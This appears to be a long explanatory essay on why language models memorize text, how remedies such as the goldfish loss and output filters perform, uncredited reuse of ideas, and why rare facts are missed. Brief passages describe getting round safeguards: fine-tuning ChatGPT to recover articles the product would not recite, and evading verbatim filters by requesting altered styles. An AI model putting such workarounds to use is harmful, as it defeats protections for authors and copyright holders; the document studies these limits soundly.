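Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a passage of 256 tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.999 reproduces the whole passage 77 per cent of the time. If one token in three is a gap that the model can guess with probability 0.95, this falls to about 1 per cent. For a run of 16 tokens, the drop is much smaller, from 98 to 75 per cent.

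The software has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model could learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. It therefore decides whether to skip a token by running the tokens just before it (13 in the original experiments) through a hash function, a formula that always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. Using fewer tokens would damage useful knowledge. With seven, for example, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

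In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles with the ordinary penalty and none when one token in four was left out of the penalty. Models trained this way did about as well on standard tests as ordinarily trained models, but they learned more slowly, needing 26.7 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 20 billion. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) compared different values of *k* and found that skipping more tokens suppresses copying better but makes the model worse at prediction.

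Skipping tokens in training has mostly worked well in later experiments on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on book passages repeated up to 128 times. Each output's score was the length of the longest series of tokens it shared with the original in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the original's length. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4 despite skipping only 2 per cent of tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports further training of existing models with 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia pages, with half the tokens skipped. Exact copying stayed near the level for pages left out of that training. It rose slightly in the 405-billion model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens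 in pretraining.

The most realistic test is Apertus, a pair of openly documented Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The developers used the goldfish loss throughout pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, skipping about 2 per cent of them. They planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training text, between 1 and 128 times each, and later prompted the models with the openings. *Apertus* (2025) reports that outputs scored about 0.18 on the same overlap measure however often a passage had occurred, about the same as for books outside the planted set. The longest unbroken match averaged about 1 per cent of the passage. Some scores were low because the models got stuck repeating themselves. The developers therefore reran the test with random sampling of tokens, which produced normally varied prose, and the scores hardly changed.

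The method failed on only 22 of 10,672 test passages, which scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from canonical works, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Besides the planted copies, the training text contained many versions of these works from the web, with different line breaks or spacing. A difference of one token changes the hash, so the gaps fell in different places in different versions, and together the versions covered the whole text. Famous modern novels also circulate in several editions, scans and pirated copies, so the method may well be weakest for the books whose owners are most likely to sue.

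### Removable parts and unlearning

Some researchers try to confine memorized text to a part of the network that they can then remove. *Memorization Sinks* reserves certain units for memorization and assigns each training document its own selection of them, so that repeated text collects there while the shared units learn what documents have in common. After training, the researchers switch off the reserved units. In a test on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, the model without its reserved units predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its prediction error on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to roughly 66 per cent of the error of a model that hadn't memorized them. The method had removed a good deal of the memorized text, but not all of it. An altered copy of a document might also be assigned different units, much as it gets different gaps under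 the goldfish loss.

That approach doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) deletes some of a trained model's attention heads, the components that relate tokens to earlier ones, and tests this on models with between 1.5 and 6.9 billion weights. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) inserts a layer just before the output that removes some of the detail exact recall needs. Both methods take much less computation than retraining, but the inserted layer leaves the original weights unchanged, and anyone who has those weights can remove the layer.

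Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it stops producing particular text. Hans and colleagues mention reports that companies have used such methods to head off lawsuits, and recommend keeping them for last-minute touch-ups. It is hard to show that the text is gone, because post-training can hide a passage without erasing it, as the experiments with extra training on Murakami's novels suggested. Cooper describes how Javier Rando gave ChatGPT extra training through OpenAI's public service and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the normal product would not recite. Neither case involved unlearning, but extra training might also bring back a novel that a model seems to have unlearned.

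### Filters on output

A company can also check the output without changing the weights. A filter keeps an index of the training text and makes the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a forbidden match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocks every exact match and shows that the model still leaks training text.

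A filter that blocks exact copies can still let near copies through, because when it forbids one token, the model picks another and can then return to the stored passage. Users can cause this on purpose by asking for a slightly different style. For example, a passage in capital letters need not match the original character for character, though any reader would recognise it. Ippolito and colleagues found that even the original prompts sometimes still drew out memorized information. A filter with looser matching would catch more near copies but would also block more innocent text, such as common phrases and properly attributed quotations. A filter also protects only the product that includes it, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without one.

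### Formal guarantees

The evidence that the remedies work comes only from tests so far, and a cleverer test may defeat them. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, but the guarantee covers single examples, and Hans and colleagues point out that it fails for a document that appears many times in the training data. Differential privacy also lowers accuracy, most of all on rare cases, as Feldman's theory predicts.

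Near access-freeness is a guarantee designed for copyright. For each protected work *c*, it compares the real model with a hypothetical "safe" model that never had access to *c*. In its strictest version, the real model meets the standard on a prompt *x* if *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_*c*(*y* | *x*) for every work *c* and every output *y*, where *k* is a small number. If each token in a 50-token passage again has a probability of 0.3, this time under the safe model, the real model would almost never produce the whole passage, even with *k* = 20, which allows a factor of about a million.

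Developers could in theory meet the standard by training two models and combining them. They would divide the training text so that each protected work falls in only one half, train one model on each half, and make an output likely only when both models give it a high probability. Each model would then learn from only half the data. The text would also be hard to divide for a famous book, because its best-known passages appear on thousands of other pages and would end up in both halves.

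*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this guarantee and still enable word-for-word copying. One gap is that the guarantee covers each prompt separately. For the same passage with *k* = 2, it allows only a factor of four. But if a user asks for one token at a time, the bound on each token's probability is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. Fifty prompts could then yield the entire passage. The other gap is that a prompt may contain ideas from the work. Copyright doesn't protect those ideas, and they may be enough to steer the model to the original wording.

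### Which parts are fundamental

Only a modest part of the copying is unavoidable in principle. When data has a long tail of unrelated cases, any learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy has to keep information about individual examples in its weights, whatever its design. But it does not have to recite pages of prose, and Apertus avoids doing so, at least for passages that occur up to 128 times in consistent form.

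Models tend to store repeated text because the ordinary training penalty rewards them for storing whatever recurs. The goldfish loss makes a small change to that penalty and removes most long copying at 70 billion weights, while the model still learns by predicting human text. The copying of moderately repeated text therefore looks like an early-stage limit that persists where developers haven't adopted a remedy.

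The copying of very famous works is harder to classify as a fundamental or early-stage limit. Better software for recognising altered copies should help, and mismatched line breaks are a minor obstacle. But deduplication, the goldfish loss and output filters all lack a precise rule for when two stretches of text count as the same passage. Existing models are a separate problem, because no method has been shown to erase a book from finished weights, and the dependable alternative is to train again without it.

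All of these remedies target the copying of exact wording. When Hans and colleagues added Wikipedia articles to the training text, goldfish models could not recite the articles but learned as much from them as ordinarily trained models did, judging by their improvement on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

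## Reusing other people's ideas without credit

A model can pass on an author's argument without reciting her sentences. Copyright law mostly permits this because, as Im (2026) points out in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, it doesn't protect ideas or methods. Scientists are stricter and expect anyone who states a result to cite whoever published it earlier, even if the wording differs, because appointments and grants depend on who gets the credit.

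### How the source gets lost

Pretraining adds each small adjustment of the weights to all the earlier ones. If *g*ₜ is the adjustment from batch *t* of the text and *θ*₀ stands for the random starting weights, the finished weights are

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_T

The sum of the training updates doesn't preserve the individual updates, just as a bank balance doesn't show which deposits went into it. Ten papers that prove the same lemma change many of the same weights in similar directions, and afterwards nobody can tell from the weights which paper caused which change.

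Models do name sources, often correctly. "Pythagoras" appears next to his theorem in thousands of documents, so models learn to predict the name along with the theorem. But a model has to learn who came up with an idea separately from the idea itself. An idea from an obscure paper may turn up in lecture notes, a survey and a forum answer, while the author's name appears beside it once or not at all. Developers also cut long documents into pieces for training, so a model can be trained on a proof without the title page that names its author.

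Mossel asks whether recalling a fact with its source is computationally much harder than recalling the fact alone. Storage, at least, doesn't seem to be the obstacle. A label that identifies one document among a billion takes about 30 bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues estimated, it would occupy eight or nine of a model's billions of weights. The ordinary training penalty does little to make the model store such labels, since most text doesn't say where its ideas came from.

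### Reasoning or retrieval?

A model can produce the same text whether it works out a lemma or rewords someone else's. Mossel argues that telling these cases apart requires the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model with its weights, and the complete transcript of prompts and responses. The transcript matters because the scientists may have supplied the decisive idea themselves, perhaps in an earlier chat that the product summarised and carried over. Developers also keep updating their products, so repeating the experiment may test a different model. Because the major commercial developers withhold the data, he concludes that claims of machine reasoning fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation.

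He also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. Models rarely announce a discovery themselves. When a user asks whether a result is new, the model reports that it searched and found nothing, and the user then announces the result as new.

This describes the problem well, but the conclusion about refutation is too strong. Anyone who produces the earlier paper can refute the claim that a result is new, even without access to the model. The missing data prevent scrutiny only of the narrower claim that the model worked the result out.

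Nor would full disclosure always settle that narrower claim. Suppose a search of the training data turns up an equivalent lemma in a paper from 1987. The model could have stored it, but it could also have derived it. If the search finds nothing, the lemma may still be there in another notation or language, as Mossel himself says. The decisive experiment would be to train the model again without the 1987 paper. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, the influence of a document *d* is

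*I*(*d*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*₋*d*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*₋*d* is the probability under a model trained on everything except *d*. If *I*(*d*) is close to zero, the paper made no difference. Each such measurement costs an entire training run, so for a large model nobody can do this paper by paper.

Mossel goes further and says that "automated plagiarism" is already widespread in the theoretical disciplines. He reasons that models recite other people's wording and many scientists now write with them, so other people's ideas should be getting into papers without credit too. He may be right, but he inferred this and did not count cases.

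### Open problems and later dates

No model can copy a proof that nobody has written, so solving an open problem is evidence against copying, provided experts watch the problem closely enough to know that it is still open. They watch few problems more closely than the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved it. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct. They would hardly have overlooked a published solution, so the model can't have taken the complete proof from the literature.

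The model could still have learned something from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related equations, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster, who says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. In a statement that Willison also quotes, OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models. De-identifying a conversation removes whatever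 identifies the person, but the ideas may remain, as The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* notes.

This doesn't establish that OpenAI's model used the pair's ideas, but outsiders can't check. More researchers will face this problem as they do more of their unfinished work inside these products. The Indian Express reports that another mathematician, Andreas Thom, has asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations informed an earlier OpenAI result. An OpenAI researcher told him they did not, but Thom says he still doesn't know whether the company trained on those conversations.

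Another way to check for copying is to test a model on results published after its training data ends. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a paper on gradient descent, a standard way of finding the lowest point of a function. The paper had appeared in March 2025, about six months after the stated end of the model's training data. It proved a property for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function can curve, and showed that the property can fail beyond 1.75/*L*. GPT-5 Pro proved the property up to 1.5/*L*. By then, a revision of the paper had proved it up to 1.75/*L*, using what Bubeck called a different proof. If GPT-5 Pro had copied the revision, it would more likely have returned the better bound.

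This kind of check should use the date of first public appearance, including talks and drafts, and the model must have no web access during the test. Text used in post-training can also be more recent than the advertised cutoff.

Mossel suggests a statistical version that compares a model's answers on older and newer knowledge. Suppose a model can derive a share *s* of results unaided, and recalls a share *m* of the rest if they are old enough to be in its training text. It will then get *s* + *m*(1 − *s*) of the old results right, and *s* of the new ones. Scores of 70 per cent on old results and 40 per cent on new ones would give *m* = 0.5. The calculation assumes that old and new results are equally hard, but new results often build on other new results that the model hasn't seen, which would lower its score on them for a reason unrelated to copying. Because *m* is a rate, it also can't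 identify the source of a particular lemma.

### Looking for the sources of machine-written proposals

The best measurement of uncredited reuse in research comes from *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025). In an earlier study by Si and others, experts judged a shuffled mix of human and machine-written research proposals and rated the machine-written ones as more novel. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts in language processing to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

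The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them for this study, using the program from the earlier study. Four were proposals that Si and others had showcased, and ten were papers showcased by the makers of The AI Scientist, an automated research system. Experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

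The source authors confirmed copying, meaning a score of 4 or 5, in 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent). Counting the cases where the authors could not be reached raises the total to 18 (36 per cent). Experts called only two documents completely original. Copying was confirmed in 5 of the 14 showcased documents and 7 of the 36 new ones.

One of the showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how sure a model is of an answer. It generates several answers, compares them in pairs, builds a network from the comparisons and computes a score from the network. A 2023 paper by Lin and others had already described these steps. The proposal uses the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the earlier study, who were judging novelty and feasibility, did not notice the match. A method is hard to recognise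 under new names unless one is looking for it, and I think this explains the two studies' different findings better than carelessness among the first reviewers does.

The 24 per cent figure is uncertain. The 50 documents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would run from about 14 to 37 per cent. People told to find plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. More importantly, nobody searched human-written proposals equally hard. Graduate students also propose ideas that turn out to exist already, so the study doesn't show whether the model did worse than they do.

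The program also retrieved related papers and used them to generate the ideas, so some of the copying may have come from papers in the prompt rather than from the model's weights. In those cases, a simple fix would be for the program to keep the reference.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested automatic detectors. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and measured how often two models caught the copying:

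| What the detector had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of a scholarly database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The detectors failed at finding the right paper to compare, which is harder than comparing two papers. GPT-4o scored higher from memory, probably because it had written the disguised versions. On a subset of 36 proposals, neither Turnitin, the commercial plagiarism checker, nor OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, caught any. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so the scores don't measure false alarms, which would matter a great deal to an honest author.

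### Three announced or apparent discoveries

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

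The model had done a useful literature search and pointed to the authors, but people left out the credit when they announced the results. The episode is often cited as a case of a model passing off old work as new, which is nearly the reverse of what happened. It also shows that the label "open" can be weaker evidence that a problem is unsolved when one person maintains the list than when a whole field is watching the problem.

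*Early Science Acceleration Experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, includes a case where the model's answer did omit the credit. GPT-5 gave a correct proof for a problem about collections of networks, known as clique-avoiding codes, but did not mention that the proof had already been published. The paper presents the episode as a warning. It is unknown whether GPT-5 had stored the proof or found it again, but the mathematicians owed the earlier author a citation either way.

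The third case is still in dispute. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks on their own) searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes, an arrangement that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR.

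Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) sets out his evidence. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he advised filed a patent application that covers them and names him as a co-inventor. His group hadn't published its findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others in the field had known about the work for years.

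Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists couldn't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged that earlier research identified the enzyme itself. Its claim was about the pattern beside the enzyme, and Mestre says his group spotted that pattern more than a year before. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

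Mestre's case that he found the system first looks strong. His case that Claude drew on his work is much weaker, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. A shared discovery is weaker evidence of contact than a shared odd phrase, because two people searching the same public DNA can find the same gene independently. He has reasonable grounds for suspicion, since the system is rare and hard to spot and both groups turned to the same 2022 experiment for evidence. But 950 agents working for 21 hours did about 20,000 agent-hours of searching, and a public dataset of RNA from exactly this type of virus would attract anybody asking the question. The agents' full transcripts would show whether any prompt or document steered them, and an independent audit of the training data could test the company's denial. Nobody has established what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

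### Putting the sources back

If ordinary training discards sources, developers could train models to keep them. Khalifa and others tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They gave each document an identifier, trained the model to associate the identifier with the document's contents, and then post-trained it to output the identifier along with its answer. In tests with invented biographies, a model with about a billion weights learned to cite the supporting document without getting much worse at predicting text. It cited well only when the training included altered versions of each document. Each invented fact had a single known source, but for a method that appears in 5,000 papers, someone would first have to decide which papers the model should cite.

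Other tools trace an output after the model has produced it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and its *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of tokens of that text within seconds for exact matches with a model's answer. This helps identify copied phrases, but a search for exact wording would miss the "resonance graph". OLMoTrace's developers also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

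Grosse and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), came closer to tracing ideas. They estimated the influence *I*(*d*) mathematically instead of retraining the models, which had up to 52 billion weights. In small models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the output. In larger ones, they more often shared its theme. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so even a perfect version of this method would often return a long list of passages that each had a small influence. The estimates are also approximate, and the researchers could search only part of the training text.

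Most products take the simpler route of retrieval and cite the documents they find. The gain over citing from memory is large. Gupta and Pruthi report a finding by OpenScholar's developers that models without search invented 78 to 90 per cent of the papers they cited. The same developers put their own system's citation accuracy on a par with human experts. Other tests have been less flattering:

- Gao, Yen and colleagues, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), found that on one set of explanatory questions even the best models lacked complete support from their citations about half the time.
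- Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), gave eight chatbots with web search extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60 per cent of 1,600 answers were wrong, although the researchers had picked extracts that an ordinary Google search could place.

These figures describe systems from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may well do better. But better search alone won't solve the problem that a citation can support a statement without being its source. OpenScholar is good at finding papers that support a claim, yet it found none of the 36 disguised sources.

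Missing credit therefore looks like an early-stage limit when a fact has one clear origin, because the weights have room to store the source and training can put it there. There may be no single source to name for an idea that reached the model in fragments from thousands of texts.

### People forget their sources too

People also reuse ideas without credit, sometimes because they mistake a remembered idea for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In experiments by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy in 1989, people took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments, and later had to recall their own answers and think of new ones. Between about 3 and 9 per cent of the responses had come from somebody else in the group. That figure isn't comparable to Gupta and Pruthi's 24 per cent, because listing instruments is very different from designing a research project, but it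 shows that honest people don't always know where their ideas came from.

In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar, Smith, who published an argument in 1975. A researcher who has never heard of Smith publishes a paragraph from ChatGPT that closely follows her argument. Earp and colleagues compare this with a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot her, and passes on her idea as advice. They see two main differences. First, a single model advises many researchers at once. Second, it makes sense to hold the colleague at least partly responsible for the lapse, but not to hold a language model responsible.

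They also point out that Smith's paper may have had almost no effect on the paragraph. A model trained on millions of papers might have produced the same argument even if she had never written hers. In the notation used earlier, *I*(*d*) for her paper could be close to zero. They think this complicates the question of whether anyone has wronged her.

The comparison with human memory fairly answers the charge that models do something no honest thinker does. It complicates the question of blame, but I don't think it changes what the researcher should do. Scientists cite earlier work even when they rediscovered it independently. That duty depends on what is in the literature, so researchers should search it before publishing, even though almost nobody can check what is in a model's weights.

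Disclosing the use of ChatGPT doesn't repair the omission either because, as Earp and colleagues write, it stops the researcher from taking undeserved credit but gives none to Smith. Leaving out Smith's name also harms readers. In their example, a critic found a subtle error in Smith's paper in 1978, and another scholar corrected it in 1981. A researcher who receives the argument without Smith's name can't trace it to the criticism or the correction, and may publish the error again.

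## Why rare facts are missing from a model's memory

A model learns a fact, like a passage, through repetition, but the repetitions don't need to share any wording. Thousands of web pages, including biographies, travel guides and school essays, connect Dante with Florence. Training on each one makes the model slightly more likely to output "Florence" when a text about Dante calls for his birthplace, and together they create an association that works in almost any sentence. The melting point of an obscure compound may appear only in one journal article and a supplier's data sheet. Each makes a small adjustment to the model's weights, and the rest of training, which changes the same weights, may erase both adjustments.

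Much specialist knowledge is rare, like the melting point. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the research on rare and specialist facts and reports that models still fail on them, even though larger models do better on average.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They took general-knowledge questions, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer. To find these documents, they searched 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognises the names of people, places and things. For the Dante question, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

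The count of joint mentions is a rough measure. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful. But simpler counts predicted accuracy less well. Among facts with fewer than five joint mentions, accuracy was unrelated to the number of documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer.

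BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of the questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it contained around 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions do not seem to be harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the model had already got most of them wrong.

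For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 10¹⁵, a thousand times smaller, and doesn't explain the difference. The largest model on the line had 1.76 × 10¹¹ weights, so the 10¹⁸ estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly six million. It also assumes that developers change nothing except size. The result is good evidence that increasing size alone is a slow way to learn rare facts, but it is a poor guide to how large future models must be.

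Collecting more web text also looked unpromising. Largely the same facts were common or rare in five text collections that different groups had assembled, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A bigger collection of the same kind mostly adds text about subjects that are already well covered, such as Dante.

### Room in the weights

A model could miss rare facts because it lacks the capacity to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with invented people. A program gave each person random details, such as a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and wrote biographies from them. The researchers therefore knew exactly how much information there was to learn and how often each fact appeared in the training data. A birth date was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and all of a person's details except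 the name came to 47.6 bits.

The researchers trained models of up to half a billion weights on as many as 20 million such people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, in any wording, the models held at most about 2 bits per weight, and the design of the network made little difference. At that rate, a birth date takes up roughly eight weights' worth of room, and the researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. After 100 exposures, the models held only about 1 bit per weight.

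Other estimates suggest that models have plenty of room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with the 3.6 bits of Morris and colleagues to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. It also cites an estimate by Lu and others that a model would need about 10¹² weights to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, if it trained on them 100 times. That is at least a thousand times smaller than the model Kandpal and colleagues projected for rare facts. Both numbers are extrapolations, but the gap between them suggests that rare facts are missing more because they appear too seldom in training than because models lack space.

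Unrelated text makes the shortage worse. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, it stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the extra text. When it saw each fact 1,000 times, it stored about 77% as much. Highly repetitive filler did not reduce the amount stored.

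When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the filler reduced the knowledge stored at 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20. A reliable website's name at the top of each of its pages could serve as such a marker, and the model would learn on its own which names signal useful text.

These experiments used small models and artificial facts with no connection to one another. Real facts are often related (a chemist can roughly guess a melting point from a compound's structure), which should make them easier to learn. Even so, the experiments plausibly explain BLOOM's results, since a fact with ten relevant documents appears perhaps ten times in training, among an enormous amount of unrelated text.

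### Stored but unusable

A model can also store a fact but be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training a model on the biographies, training it further on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asking it about the other half. The model could answer if the biographies came in many different wordings. If each person's biography always used the same sentences in the same order, the model could recite it but answered almost none of the questions.

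If a person's birth date always appears in the same wording, the model can learn it as whatever follows a particular string of words. Varied wordings have little in common except the person and the date, so the model does better to connect those two directly. In these experiments, the extra variety did not reduce the model's capacity, and sometimes increased it, because the model no longer used capacity to store sentence structure. A specialist measurement that one paper reports, and that others copy in the same phrase, may therefore be stored in the weights and still not come out when somebody asks for it in ordinary words.

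It is an open question how much of the problem in large models is of this kind. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall, more than storage, now limits models. Its tests are meant to separate the two. If a model can complete a fact when given the surrounding source text but can't answer a plain question about it, the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it. The questions also vary in how closely they follow the source's wording and in their direction. For instance, one might name a person and ask for a book, while another names the book and asks for the person.

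### Facts the model never saw

Some facts are missing because the training text never mentioned them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will state falsehoods in place of such facts, at a rate that can be estimated in advance. The estimate uses the number of facts that appeared once in the training text to infer how many never appeared. The errors fall on the facts that never appeared, so the common summary that models must err on facts they saw once is wrong.

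Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements about who caught which museum beetle, where and when. Famous specimens appear in many catalogues, but 2,000 of the statements describe a catch mentioned nowhere else in the text. Removing one statement at random therefore has a 20 per cent chance of removing its fact from the text entirely. The next beetle statement from the same sources is almost like the one removed, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that its fact is missing from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

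A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. A calibrated model must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to catches absent from its training data. It has no way to distinguish the real ones, and the possible combinations of beetle, collector, place and date vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20 per cent therefore goes to false combinations, and about one statement in five will be wrong when the model writes about beetles without a prompt.

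The model could avoid these errors by repeating only statements it had read. But it would then assign zero probability to a fifth of new beetle text, which training penalizes very heavily.

With a probability of at least 99 per cent, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

error rate ≥ *m*/*n* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *m* is the number of facts that occur exactly once and *n* is the number of statements, counting repeats. It matters that *n* includes the repeats. If the text instead contained 10,000 different catches, 2,000 of them mentioned once and 8,000 mentioned five times each, *n* would be 42,000 and the estimate would fall below 5 per cent.

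The 20 per cent is also an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum. With 10,000 statements, the last term subtracts 7 points, so the guaranteed minimum is at most 13 per cent. For birthdays, there is no guarantee, because there are only 364 wrong dates for every right one and the third term therefore subtracts 82 points. A later theorem by Kalai and colleagues subtracts only about half a point for the limited number of wrong dates, but its allowance for chance is larger, at (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. That allowance falls below one point only at about 230 million examples. Real error rates may well be close to the estimate with much less data, but the proofs don't guarantee it.

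Kalai and Vempala assume that everything in the training text is true, that the world doesn't change, and that the documents are independent and contain at most one such fact each. The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement much more likely than another. Real beetle records are less arbitrary, since a collector who was in Peru on Monday was probably not in Norway on Tuesday. A model that learned such patterns would make fewer errors. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic or anything else that follows rules.

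The theorem also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it outputs a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

The bound doesn't cover facts the model has seen several times, which matters for specialist knowledge. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get these facts wrong. Their example is references to published papers, which models were notorious for inventing even though such references usually appear on several web pages. BLOOM missed about three-quarters of the questions with around ten relevant documents. The proof doesn't make such failures inevitable, and they look like a consequence of how developers train models.

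### Declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala's framework leaves out the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add it, and conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The program predicts text very badly, so it isn't calibrated and the bound doesn't apply to it.

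Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If raising or lowering a group of its probabilities would bring them closer to the real frequencies, that change would also lower the training penalty, so training tends to make it. Post-training can make calibration worse. GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

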